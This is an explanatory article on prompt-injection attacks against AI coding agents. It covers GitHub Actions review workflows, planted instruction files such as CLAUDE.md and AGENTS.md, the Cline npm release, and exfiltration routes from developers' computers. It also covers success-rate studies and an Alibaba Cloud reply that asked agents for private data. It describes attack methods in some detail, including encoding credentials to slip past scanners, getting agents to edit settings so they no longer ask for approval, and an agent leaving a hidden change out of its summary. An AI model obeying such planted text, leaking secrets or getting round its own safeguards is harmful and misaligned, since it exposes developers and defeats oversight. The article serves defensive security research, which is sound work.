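By default, GitHub withholds the maintainers' secrets from a workflow started by a fork's pull request, and maintainers can require their approval for each run. A workflow triggered by `pull_request_target` does get those secrets. Maintainers who want a commercial model to automatically review outsiders' work have a reason to use this trigger, because the workflow needs the model's API key, which is one of the secrets.

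In September 2026, a GitHub search returned about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 that mention Google's Gemini CLI Action. Many of these will be safe. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, traced text from strangers through 13,392 workflows and confirmed 496 exploitable flaws, or one for every 27 workflows. In some cases the agent doesn't need a dangerous tool, because a later script acts on its answer. One workflow in OpenAI's own Codex repository asked the agent to pick labels for a new issue, and a script then applied whatever the agent returned. The 496 flaws are exploitable under the study's assumptions, so the figure doesn't show how often a model would follow an attacker's instructions.

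### Eleven attacks on real workflows

For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository, installs a real workflow and submits a pull request or issue that contains the payload. It waits for the workflow to finish, checks what happened and deletes the repository. If the attack is meant to steal a token, code can check whether the token appears in a comment. If it is meant to produce a misleading review, a language model judges the review, and the researchers checked each of those verdicts by hand.

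Isbarov and colleagues tried eleven attacks on five workflows from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, which makes an open-source coding agent. They used the providers' published configurations, except that they switched Google's workflow to the trigger that exposes secrets, an option Google documents with a security warning.

Not every attack applies to every workflow. Of 23 combinations, 15 succeeded:

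- 5 of 10 attempts to steal a credential
- 5 of 6 attempts to make the reviewer overlook a security flaw
- 1 of 3 attempts to list the owner's private repositories
- 4 of 4 attempts to run up the owner's AI bill.

The mildest attack runs up the owner's bill. A maximum-length pull request description that asked for a very long answer cost the owner $1.11 on Claude Opus 4.7. Even a refusal cost $0.32, because the owner pays for the model to read the text.

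Every provider had at least one high-severity failure, though a provider counts as vulnerable if any model tested in its workflow failed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest Claude and GPT models in the test, resisted every attempt to steal credentials or distort a review. The researchers ran each combination five times per model, and on GitHub the five runs always agreed. However, an attack that failed all five times could still have a success rate of up to 43%.

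### What the simulators got wrong

To compare live attacks with simulated ones, the researchers wrote ten attack tasks. Six depend on things that exist only on a real runner, two are attacks that a real runner blocks, and two are controls that a simulator can represent faithfully. They combined the tasks with five Claude and Gemini models and two jobs for the agent, which makes 100 combinations, or "channels". Of these, 69 could run both live and in three simulators: AgentDojo, InjecAgent (another benchmark with simulated tools) and ToolEmu, in which a language model invents the tools' output. In the live runs, the attack succeeded in 14 of the 69 channels and failed in 55.

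| Simulator | Real attacks detected | Real attacks missed | False alarms | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

Agreement is the share of channels on which the simulator and the live run gave the same verdict. For AgentDojo, and then for the other two, that is

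$$\frac{4+47}{69}\approx 73.9\% \qquad \frac{0+55}{69}\approx 79.7\%$$

The two simulators that detected nothing have the higher score, 79.7%. Most attacks failed live, so a program that always predicted that the attack would fail would get the same score.

AgentDojo detected some real vulnerabilities, but its results did little to predict which attacks would work live. It flagged 12 channels, and attacks worked live on 4 of them (33%). Attacks also worked live on 10 of the 57 channels it cleared (18%). The rate across all 69 channels was 20%, so knowing AgentDojo's result would hardly have changed a tester's estimate. With so few cases, the difference between 33% and 18% could easily be chance.

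The simulators miss attacks mostly because they lack credentials. GitHub's standard checkout step saves the access token in a settings file inside the copied project. On a real runner, an agent that obeys the payload and reads this file gets a working token. The simulators have no such file, so the same tool call returns nothing and the judge records a failed attack, even though the model obeyed the payload. Judging the attempted call instead of its result would probably have caught some of these cases.

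The false alarms have the opposite cause. The simulators lack two protections that the real runner has: a sandbox that removes the token from the settings the agent's commands can see, and a network rule that blocks connections to outside servers. On the real runner, an attack that tries to read the token from those settings or send data to the attacker's server fails even if the model obeys, but the simulators count it as a success.

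GitHub's rules can also determine whether an attack works. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested to the researchers planting text in the error messages of a failing test, which another agent would read while repairing the code. The attack worked five times out of five from the repository owner's account and moved a release label to code that nobody had reviewed. From an outsider's fork, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information that the workflow checks for. A simulator or a live test run only from the owner's account would have indicated a serious vulnerability.

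These error rates don't apply to simulation in general. The researchers chose six of the ten tasks because they depend on details the simulators lack, which made a high rate of missed attacks almost certain. The simulated runs also used each benchmark's own style of payload, whose wording may explain part of the difference. Isbarov and colleagues note that the three benchmarks were not designed for build pipelines, and that a simulator with a more complete model of the runner would narrow the gap.

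Building a simulator requires knowing which details matter. The researchers found the saved token only by running attacks on real machines, after three simpler attempts had failed. Documentation can also mislead. Microsoft (2026) reported that Claude Code Action ran shell commands in a sandbox that did not contain the owner's AI key, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could access the key. A simulator built on the assumption that the sandbox covered every tool would have missed this flaw. Anthropic blocked access to the relevant files in May 2026, six days after Microsoft's report.

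Simulation still saves time. A live run takes one to two minutes, but GitInject can rebuild the prompt a workflow would send and test each payload directly on the model in under five seconds. A live run then confirms the promising payloads.

### Instruction files from the attacker's branch

On a runner, the harness loads instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and GEMINI.md from the checkout, which includes the pull request's changes. An outsider can therefore add an instruction file to a pull request, and the agent will read it as the project's own rules before reviewing the pull request.

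Isbarov and colleagues used this to hide a flaw. Their pull request added code that protects a website against forged requests, but the code compared secret values in a way that leaks information through its timing. They also included an instruction file in which they wrote that a separate security team reviews such comparisons, so the agent shouldn't comment on them. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but with the file present it wrote that the comparisons were handled appropriately and raised only minor points.

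Six of nine models refused every payload in the text of a pull request or issue, leaving aside the attack on the bill. Seven of the nine obeyed both attacks placed in an instruction file. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 refused everything in the text and obeyed everything in the file. For Sonnet 4.5, ten paraphrases of each of two attacks all worked when placed in the instruction file and all failed when placed in the description.

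A good score against requests planted in descriptions doesn't show that an agent will resist instructions planted in files. Refusing a request depends on the model, while the harness controls whether a stranger's file is loaded as guidance. Training can help with both, since Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the files. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, followed the files even though it refused the requests in descriptions. Two attacks per model are too few to show a trend.

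Two of the attacks also worked in all five runs when placed in instruction files on GitLab, another code-hosting site, and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Attacks placed in the description failed on GitLab, as they had on GitHub, but stole the token every time on Hugging Face. This is perhaps because the agent there gives descriptions the same authority as instruction files, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

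*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes a GitHub account of that name that presented itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 and attacked at least seven public repositories. In February 2026, it replaced the instruction file CLAUDE.md in one of them, ambient-code/platform, with instructions to deface the project's front page and post a fake approval. The workflow loaded the file as trusted guidance, but the reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused to follow the instructions and warned the maintainers. It refused again when a second pull request presented the instructions as ordinary review guidelines. The workflow's limits on tools would also have stopped the reviewer from changing any files.

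Sonnet 4.5 had obeyed every instruction file in GitInject, so the newer model may be more resistant. But the two refusals were of the real attacker's request for conspicuous vandalism. They are weak evidence that the model would also refuse the request Isbarov and colleagues made, which was for the reviewer to leave one kind of problem to another team.

The same account also planted text in two issues at Datadog, a software monitoring company. Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report in *When an AI agent came knocking* that Claude recognised both attempts and carried on sorting the issues normally. In another Datadog repository, the account hid commands in a file name, and an ordinary script executed them. All of the successful break-ins that Sharma describes in this campaign used conventional flaws, including the worst one, a takeover of the security scanner Trivy.

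### What the countermeasures cost

Isbarov and colleagues tested several changes to the workflows against nine attacks that arrive through pull requests. They also measured how many of five legitimate review tasks the agent could still complete.

| Countermeasure | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't save the token at checkout | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
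| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files (.md) before the review | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| The three changes above together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| All four changes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |

Configuring the checkout step not to save the token takes one line and had no downside in these tests, so the researchers recommend it for every project, with or without an agent. This setting doesn't protect other secrets, such as the key for the AI model.

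Misleading reviews are harder to prevent. Restricting the agent's tools has no effect, because the agent needs no special tool to leave out a finding. Even an agent that can't merge code can tell a maintainer that a dangerous change looks fine. Removing Markdown files blocks the tested instruction files, but it also hides documentation that the agent may need to review. This defense could also become obsolete, because coding agents have begun to load instructions and custom tools from other file types.

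The author filter stops all nine attacks because all nine come from strangers. But it also ends automatic review of strangers' work, which was the reason many open-source projects installed the agent. Requiring human approval for each run has a similar drawback, and once a maintainer approves a run, the agent is as exposed as before.

### Comment and Control

GitInject attacked only repositories that its makers had set up. The security researcher Aonan Guan looked for similar weaknesses in three widely used products and published the results in April 2026, in a post available as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). The name is a play on "command and control", the server from which an attacker directs hijacked machines. In Guan's attacks, the payload arrives in a pull request or issue and the stolen credentials come back in a comment, log or commit,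 so the attacker needs no such server.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review put pull request titles directly into its prompt and set no limits on the agent's tools. A malicious title made the agent list the credentials on the runner and publish them as a "security finding". In Google's Gemini CLI Action, an issue and a series of comments led the agent to post its own API key publicly.

GitHub's Copilot agent had more protection. It removed credentials from the environment of shell commands, scanned commits for anything that looked like a token, and allowed connections only to approved sites. Guan got past all three. The credentials were still readable in other processes on the same machine, the agent encoded them so that the scanner didn't recognise them, and GitHub was an approved site. The attack needed a person to assign the issue to Copilot, but that person would have seen only a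 harmless request, because the payload was in a comment that GitHub doesn't display.

Guan's demonstrations show that the attack was possible, but he doesn't report how many attempts failed, so they don't show how often it would succeed. He also attacked a different Anthropic workflow from the one in GitInject, so his results don't necessarily conflict with GitInject's finding that Claude models refused every request for credentials in pull request text.

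Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, blocked the command Guan had used, and told him the tool was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that another common command gives the same result, and recommends listing the few tools an agent may use instead of banning dangerous ones individually. Anthropic paid him and his collaborators $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. None of the three issued a public advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, so users of older versions may not have known they were at risk.

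A flaw in one of these tools can also spread to the projects that use it. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how a single issue could have compromised repositories that ran Claude Code Action, including Anthropic's own. Other projects download the action from Anthropic's repository, so an attacker could have passed malicious code on to them (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic fixed the main flaw within four days of the report in January. RyotaK adds that attackers had already exploited variants of the misconfigurations involved.

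### The Cline release

On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Detailed accounts from Cline, the researcher who had reported the flaw, and an outside investigation all trace the release to an agent that read issues.

The flaw dates from 21 December 2025, when Cline added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) confirms that any GitHub user could trigger the agent and that it could run shell commands. The workflow also copied each issue's title directly into the prompt.

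Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, explains how a title could lead to a release:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like a tool error and says that the agent must install a helper package before it continues.
2. Claude installs the package, which runs the attacker's code on the runner.
3. That runner has few permissions, but it shares a cache of stored files with the workflow that publishes Cline's nightly test versions. The attacker's code replaces files in the cache.
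4. The nightly workflow loads the altered files, and they steal the tokens that it uses for publishing. Those tokens also work for Cline's main releases.

Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5, the model that did best in the Gray Swan competition, installed the package in every attempt. The title contained no instruction to steal anything, and installing a package is normal for a coding agent. The harmful code was inside the package, which the model didn't inspect. GitInject's issue payloads contained more explicit requests for the token, which may be why Claude refused them.

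Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January and followed up three times, but got no answer about it. His test copy was public. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), Michael Bargury describes recovering a deleted issue from Cline's real repository. An unknown account had opened the issue on 28 January with a title copied from Khan's tests. The account closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflow failed several times in a way that Khan recognised as a sign of a tampered cache.

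Khan went public on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. Cline also tried to replace its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous sender told Khan that they held working Cline credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked every old token. Six days later, someone used the exposed npm token to publish version 2.3.0.

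The link between the issue and the release is strong but circumstantial. Bargury has "high confidence" that the account behind the issue also published the package. Khan calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it's unclear whether the attacker used it. Cline presents the flaw as the cause without tracing how the token was stolen. None of the three provides a log of Claude acting on the planted title in Cline's own repository.

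The altered version was available for about eight hours. Its only change was an extra step that installed OpenClaw without the user's consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. Downloads can include automated builds and repeated installations, so the estimate doesn't establish that 4,000 developer machines were compromised. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Endor Labs, a security company, rated the overall impact as low, partly because the package didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

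Cline's editor extension, which had about 5 million installations, was unaffected. Cline had successfully replaced the extension's publishing tokens on 9 February, but until then Khan's route could have exposed those tokens too. The attacker could have used the npm token to publish malware as easily as OpenClaw, so the impact was low more because of the payload they chose than because of any defence. Cline has since removed its issue-sorting agents, stopped using the shared cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens with credentials tied to a specific workflow run.

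## How a hijacked coding agent leaks files from a developer's computer

Cline's issue-sorting agent ran on a temporary machine that held few credentials. Developers also run coding agents such as Codex, Claude Code and Cursor on their own computers, where a hijacked agent can find much more to steal.

### What the agent can reach

A hijacked coding assistant runs commands with the developer's own privileges, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, point out. Unless a sandbox confines the agent, it can usually reach:

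- the source code of the current project and of every other project on the computer
- environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs and which often include passwords
- key files, such as the SSH keys that log a developer in to servers, and credentials for cloud accounts
- browser data, including the cookies that keep the developer logged in to websites
- personal documents and downloads.

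The attacker doesn't need to know where the developer keeps these things. In one test, the planted text asked for cloud credentials without giving their location. The agent started searching the whole disk, found this inefficient and switched to the home folder. Someone writing a conventional malicious script would have had to anticipate that problem.

### Three steps from planted text to a leaked file

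Suppose the hardware shop hires a developer, who keeps the key to the shop's payment account in a settings file. She asks her agent to install a library for printing receipts. A stranger has edited the library's README, the text file that introduces a project, so that the installation steps include sending a "configuration report" to the library's makers. The key leaks only if three things happen:

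1. The planted text arrives and works. The agent has to read the README, and the model has to accept the extra step as part of the installation.
2. The agent reads something private. The settings file has to be somewhere the agent can open, and the agent has to open it or run a program that does.
3. The data leaves. The agent needs a route to a place the attacker can see, and no filter or person stops the transfer.

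The chance of a leak is the product of the chances at each step:

$$P(\text{leak}) = P(\text{accepts}) \times P(\text{reads} \mid \text{accepts}) \times P(\text{sends} \mid \text{reads})$$

If the agent accepts the step 40% of the time, opens the settings file in half of those cases, and then gets the data out 90% of the time, the key leaks in $0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of attempts. Making any one step impossible brings this to zero, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the model to recognise the attack.

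Studies differ on which step counts as a successful attack. *CARI* (2026), a study of attacks on coding agents, records credential access separately from exfiltration and bases its main result on the whole sequence. It doesn't count an agent as hijacked if the agent only prints or describes the harmful command. Other tests count any harmful command, even if no data leaves the computer.

Liu and colleagues list many routes for the first step, including source files, file names, Slack messages and web pages. Developers also import *skills*, bundles of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a particular job. The security company Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from public sources and found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Publishing a skill required little more than a text file and a week-old GitHub account.

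If the README gets the agent to run the attacker's program, that program can carry out the second and third steps, reading the settings file and sending it. Training the model to protect private files doesn't help much in that case, because the model never opens one.

### Ways out

Data can leave through ordinary development work:

| Way out | How the data leaves | Why it can look normal |
|---|---|---|
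| Web request | The agent sends the data to the attacker's server or puts it in a web address | Agents often fetch documentation and code |
| Upload to a permitted service | The agent puts a file in an account or shared folder that the attacker can open | The developer uses the same service |
| Commit or comment | The agent writes the data into public code or a discussion | Writing code and comments is its job |
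| Rendered link or image | The agent's answer includes an address that contains the data, which leaves when the image loads or the developer clicks | The developer sees only a link or picture |
| Installed package | The agent installs the attacker's code, which reads and sends files | Most projects depend on outside packages |

Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several of these routes in *You Told Me to Do It* by planting instructions in 500 real README files. Some instructions had the agent copy a private file to a server. Others had it share the file through Google Docs or email it to a "colleague", then delete the evidence. On a commercial agent that operates a computer, up to 85% of attacks leaked the file. The rate was similar across five programming languages and wherever in the README the instructions appeared.

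None of the 15 people in their user study noticed the planted instructions. The researchers also tried 18 automatic detectors, and none was reliable without raising too many false alarms. Planted instructions are hard to filter out because legitimate installation guides are also full of instructions to download files, run scripts and contact servers.

A tool call can carry data too. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) connected coding agents to a hostile tool with a required field for the agent's hidden instructions. The agents often filled it in, even though models tend to refuse when asked for those instructions in the chat. The leak exposed the harness's instructions to the model, not the developer's files, but it shows that an agent can disclose information in what looks like a routine tool call.

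The package route has led to real thefts. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a software company intrusion that the security firm Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker took over an active session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned Python package. The package stole access tokens, secrets and source code, and the attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 of the company's repositories. Trent doesn't explain how the attacker took over the session, so this may not have been prompt injection.

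Some of these routes stay open even if the agent has no terminal access. Liu and colleagues found that a hijacked agent could still write harmful commands into the project's source code, and the developer would then run them during normal work.

### When the destination is on the approved list

Many harnesses let an agent connect only to approved websites. This limits where the agent can send data, but usually not whose account on those sites receives it.

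In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the problem in the environment where Anthropic's Claude runs code. Its default network settings blocked most of the internet but allowed connections to Anthropic's API, which accepts file uploads. Rehberger planted text that included an attacker's access key. Claude saved some of the user's data in a file and used the key to upload it to the attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because the connection was to Anthropic.

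Anthropic first closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue outside the scope of its bug bounty programme. A few days later, it told him such leaks were in scope.

In January 2026 the security firm PromptArmor used the same route against Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works in folders on the user's own computer. The payload was in a document the user had added as a skill, and the agent uploaded a confidential file without asking for approval. Anthropic had released Cowork as a research preview a few days earlier and had warned about prompt injection. It also advised users to keep sensitive files away from the agent, which is hard to do with a product meant to work on their files.

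The same weakness affects any service where both the developer and the attacker can have accounts, such as Google Docs or GitHub. Blocking the whole service would stop the leak but also prevent the developer from using it for legitimate work. A narrower rule would allow uploads only with the developer's own key, but the filter would have to inspect each request as well as its destination.

### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

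In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported that it had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The company's *Markdown Is the New Executable* traces the attempt to AGENTS.md, an instruction file in the customer's Downloads folder, where the agent had started its session.

The file looked like a long set of engineering guidelines. According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026), a section near the end contained instructions for Codex to add a "project tools" server to its own settings. Codex launches such servers automatically, and this one would have installed the package through a macOS job launcher, outside Codex's control. Codex's settings apply to the whole computer, so the server would have started again in later sessions in any folder. The section also contained instructions to start a second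 Codex session with approvals and the sandbox switched off.

Forever Security then ran the original file on an isolated virtual machine. Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless program in place of the malware. For Claude Code, the company wrote its own instruction file, which redirected the agent's traffic to a server the company controlled. This leaked a login token in about half of the tests. Forever Security found Claude harder to fool, but the two rates don't measure how much harder because they come from different attacks.

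Nobody knows how the file got into the Downloads folder. Forever Security says in its title that attackers are planting such files "from the web", and the company built a page that saves an AGENTS.md file without a click. According to David, the news site BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file without asking by default, although they show a notification, while Brave asks first. A website could therefore have planted the file, but the customer might also have downloaded it by hand, or another program might have put it there.

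The intended harm is also unclear. David notes that the campaign behind `function-color` delivers malware to Windows computers, but the install command in the file relied on macOS, so the package might have done nothing on a Mac. This is a live case of planted text steering an agent, but Forever Security stopped the installation before any code ran, and no data is known to have leaked.

Forever Security says about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, for example to tidy it. The company sells monitoring for AI agents, and KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that the company's report is also advertising and that nobody has independently checked its figures. More agents may now be exposed because in September Claude Code began loading AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md.

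The company argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. That seems too strong, since a harness could ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder or ask the developer before loading one that came from a browser.

### Web pages inside the coding tool

Some coding tools include a browser so that an agent building a website can check how the site looks. In an ordinary browser, a web page can't freely read files on the computer. A coding tool's browser lets the agent open pages written by strangers while it has free access to the developer's files.

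In autumn 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in the built-in browsers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reports that malicious pages could steal credentials, access local files, and persuade agents to disable their own safeguards.

Only persuading the model is clearly prompt injection. A page might instead steal a credential by exploiting a software error in the browser, without the model reading any text. The number of affected tools therefore doesn't show how many models would obey a planted instruction.

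Earlier flaws let attackers disable a safeguard by persuading the agent. Liu and colleagues describe one in GitHub Copilot, where the rule requiring approval for terminal commands was in an editor settings file that the agent could change. Text in a source file could get the agent to edit those settings so that commands no longer needed approval. In versions of Cursor before 2.0, hidden instructions on a website could lead the agent to run commands on the developer's computer without approval.

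### A repository that looked clean

Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems, demonstrated a related attack in mid-2026. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) reports that a GitHub repository that looked clean could expose Claude Code to prompt injection and lead to a *reverse shell*. A reverse shell is a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

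With a reverse shell, the attacker can do the second and third steps directly, looking through the developer's files and sending them over the open connection, so the attacker has to fool the model only once. The agent's log would show how the connection started, but probably not which files the attacker took.

The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, built a similar attack that exploits a defensive use of agents. The user only has to ask an agent to assess the code of a third-party library. According to The Hacker News, the README recommends running the project's own security checker before contributing. The agent treats this script as part of its task and runs it, which starts the attacker's program.

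The institute targeted Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and Codex running GPT-5.5. Claude Code asks users to confirm that they trust a folder when a repository contains certain configuration files, but an ordinary README doesn't trigger the question. Anthropic had released three patches for attacks through configuration files in the previous six months, but none covered this route. The exploit is a proof of concept, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

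### How often attacks succeed

The 84% figure often cited in discussions of coding agents comes from AIShellJack, a test framework presented in *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers placed 314 payloads in coding-rule files that Cursor and GitHub Copilot loaded as guidance, then asked the agents to tidy up real codebases. The attacks succeeded 66.9% to 84.1% of the time across five codebases when Cursor chose the model automatically. The researchers compared the two editors on only one codebase, where attacks on Copilot succeeded 52.2% of the time with Claude 4 Sonnet and 41.1% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

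These rates count an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that at least partly matched the attacker's aim. In a manual check, 89.6% of the successful attacks were complete. Only nine of the 314 payloads were meant to send data out, and they succeeded in 25 of 45 runs (55.6%). The researchers had turned off command approval, as many developers do. The models are now old, so the results are mostly of historical interest.

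Newer tests differ too much in their methods to form a trend:

| Test | Agent and model | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Cursor, automatic choice of model | Agent runs a matching command | 66.9–84.1% |
| Zhu and colleagues, 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Secret reaches a test server | 8.6–45.5%, by task |
| *AutoRedClaw*, 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Standard indirect injection works | 23.3% |
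| *AutoRedClaw*, 2026 | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | Standard indirect injection works | 16.7% |

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the strictest definition. They put data-stealing code in 20 real repositories and ran Codex 1,920 times. The secret reached the server in 45.5% of runs when the user asked Codex to run the project's tests, 24.9% when the task was to set up the project, 14.8% when it was to add a feature, and 8.6% when it was to fix a bug. Asking for the tests tells Codex to execute the files that hold the attack, and Codex is also less likely to inspect those files first.

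Like LivePI's package attacks, this isn't quite prompt injection, because the agent only has to run the code. In one breakdown of the test-running results, the agent read the poisoned file in 72.3% of runs, and the secret leaked in 51.3% of those, or $0.723 \times 0.513 \approx 37.1\%$ of all runs. The total leak rate was 44.7%, so in another 7.6% of runs the secret leaked although the agent had never read the file.

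Adding security rules to the agent's instructions produced more warnings but didn't clearly reduce leaks. Often the warning came only after the code had run. Very short, vague requests reduced leaks slightly, apparently because the agent did less work. In one example, it ran two test commands instead of six and never reached the poisoned tests.

In AIShellJack, by contrast, the user's request made little difference. With each of five versions of the request, 15 to 19 of 20 attacks succeeded, probably because the agent loaded the poisoned rules regardless of the task. It mattered much more whether the payload presented the harmful command as a required part of the work. Of two versions of the payload that no longer did, one failed in all 20 attempts and the other succeeded once in 20.

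Instruction files remain an effective way to attack coding agents. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), attacks through AGENTS.md succeeded in 63.3% of cases on Codex with GPT-5.4, compared with 23.3% for standard injections. Attacks through CLAUDE.md on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 13.3% of cases. But Claude Code completed only 36.7% of the user's tasks while under attack, so some attacks may have failed because it did less overall.

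Newer models are also vulnerable. *Trojan Horse* (2026), a method for poisoning repositories automatically, reports exfiltration rates of 50–100% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 50–73.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol. These ranges come from small groups of 14 to 26 cases, and an automatic search produced the attacks, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a typical payload would succeed.

Real attacks seem much rarer than these rates might suggest. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text aimed at AI. They found 43 attacks, 19 of which were attempts to obtain secrets. When they replayed all 43 against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them.

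Their search of READMEs is closer to the developer's situation. Among the two million most popular repositories, only four had attacks hidden in their READMEs. These attacks used two different payloads, neither designed to steal files. But the search covered only text that GitHub doesn't display. It would have missed a visible recommendation like the one in the AI Now Institute's exploit, as well as any file that arrives in a Downloads folder.

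### Leaks that need no injection

A coding agent can also leak files through ordinary software flaws. Plugin4Shell, a flaw that AIR Security disclosed in September 2026, affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Plugin marketplaces lock each plugin to a reviewed version. As Trent explains, the agents requested that version but never checked that the code they received matched it, so whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute other code. Claude Code and Codex updated plugins automatically, so users didn't have to do anything to receive the substituted code.

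The attack did not depend on any decision by the model, so an agent would have been vulnerable even if its model had detected every planted instruction. But an ordinary patch can fix the flaw completely. Anthropic and OpenAI released patches, while Google retired Gemini CLI instead. Microsoft had not yet patched Copilot when AIR Security published its findings.

Another flaw involves Git, the program that tracks changes to code. A project's Git settings can make Git run another program, and some agents call Git in the background as soon as they open a folder. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* reports that the attack works if the project arrives with those settings, for example in a zip file from a colleague. A normal download through Git doesn't copy these settings.

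Some attacks combine compromised software with planted text. NVIDIA describes a compromised library that detects Codex and writes a malicious AGENTS.md file. The agent then adds a five-minute delay to the developer's program and leaves the change out of its summary. OpenAI concluded that this adds little risk beyond the compromised library. That is a good argument for file theft, because the library's code can already read and send files. It is weaker for hidden changes to the program, because the developer expects the agent to edit code and may rely on its summary.

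An agent can leak secrets with no attacker involved. In *'I leaked secrets'*, Udinmwen (2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant instead collected all the computer's environment variables and leaked working passwords. A filter for planted instructions would have found nothing to block, but keeping the passwords out of the agent's reach would have prevented the leak.

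## Instructions returned by services that developers trust

A coding agent also reads replies from services the developer has chosen, such as a cloud provider or an error tracker. It has more reason to trust these replies than a stranger's README. In December 2026, a cloud provider put its own instructions to an agent in such replies.

### The Alibaba Cloud error message

A developer who posts as ZengLeiPro on V2EX, a Chinese forum, had an AI agent querying Alibaba Cloud through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, calls to the computing, database, billing and identity services began to fail. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some calls returned a 7,153-byte block of English text in place of the normal answer. The text was written for the agent. It claimed to come from an "analysis proxy" that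 had to verify the client, and it requested:

- the computer's login name and the email address on the developer's Git commits
- the public IP address and, for a cloud machine, its provider, region and instance
- the agent's name and model
- the address of the project's code repository
- the agent's task, its operating instructions and limits, and the tools it could use.

The developer's queries needed none of this. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* that the text listed places to look, including Claude Code's settings file. The agent was to resend its original request, with the answers attached, to an address on the same Alibaba domain. The text threatened to reject agents that didn't comply and promised that those that did would receive a code to unlock further requests.

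The list contains no passwords or access keys, so an agent that complied would have done less damage than most of the thefts from developers' computers. But an agent's task and operating instructions can reveal what a company is working on, and the commit email would link that work to a named person.

The developer supplied none of the information and never contacted the return address. The Hacker News found no sign that any other agent had sent the data, and Alibaba Cloud hasn't said whether it received any. The case shows that a live service sent an injection, but not that the injection worked. Cornelißen recommends that anyone whose agent used the tool around that time search the agent's logs for the message and for what the agent did next.

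### Tracing the text to its sender

The developer first had to find out whether the text came from Alibaba. Malware on his Mac could have replaced the tool with an altered copy, or someone on the network could have rewritten the replies.

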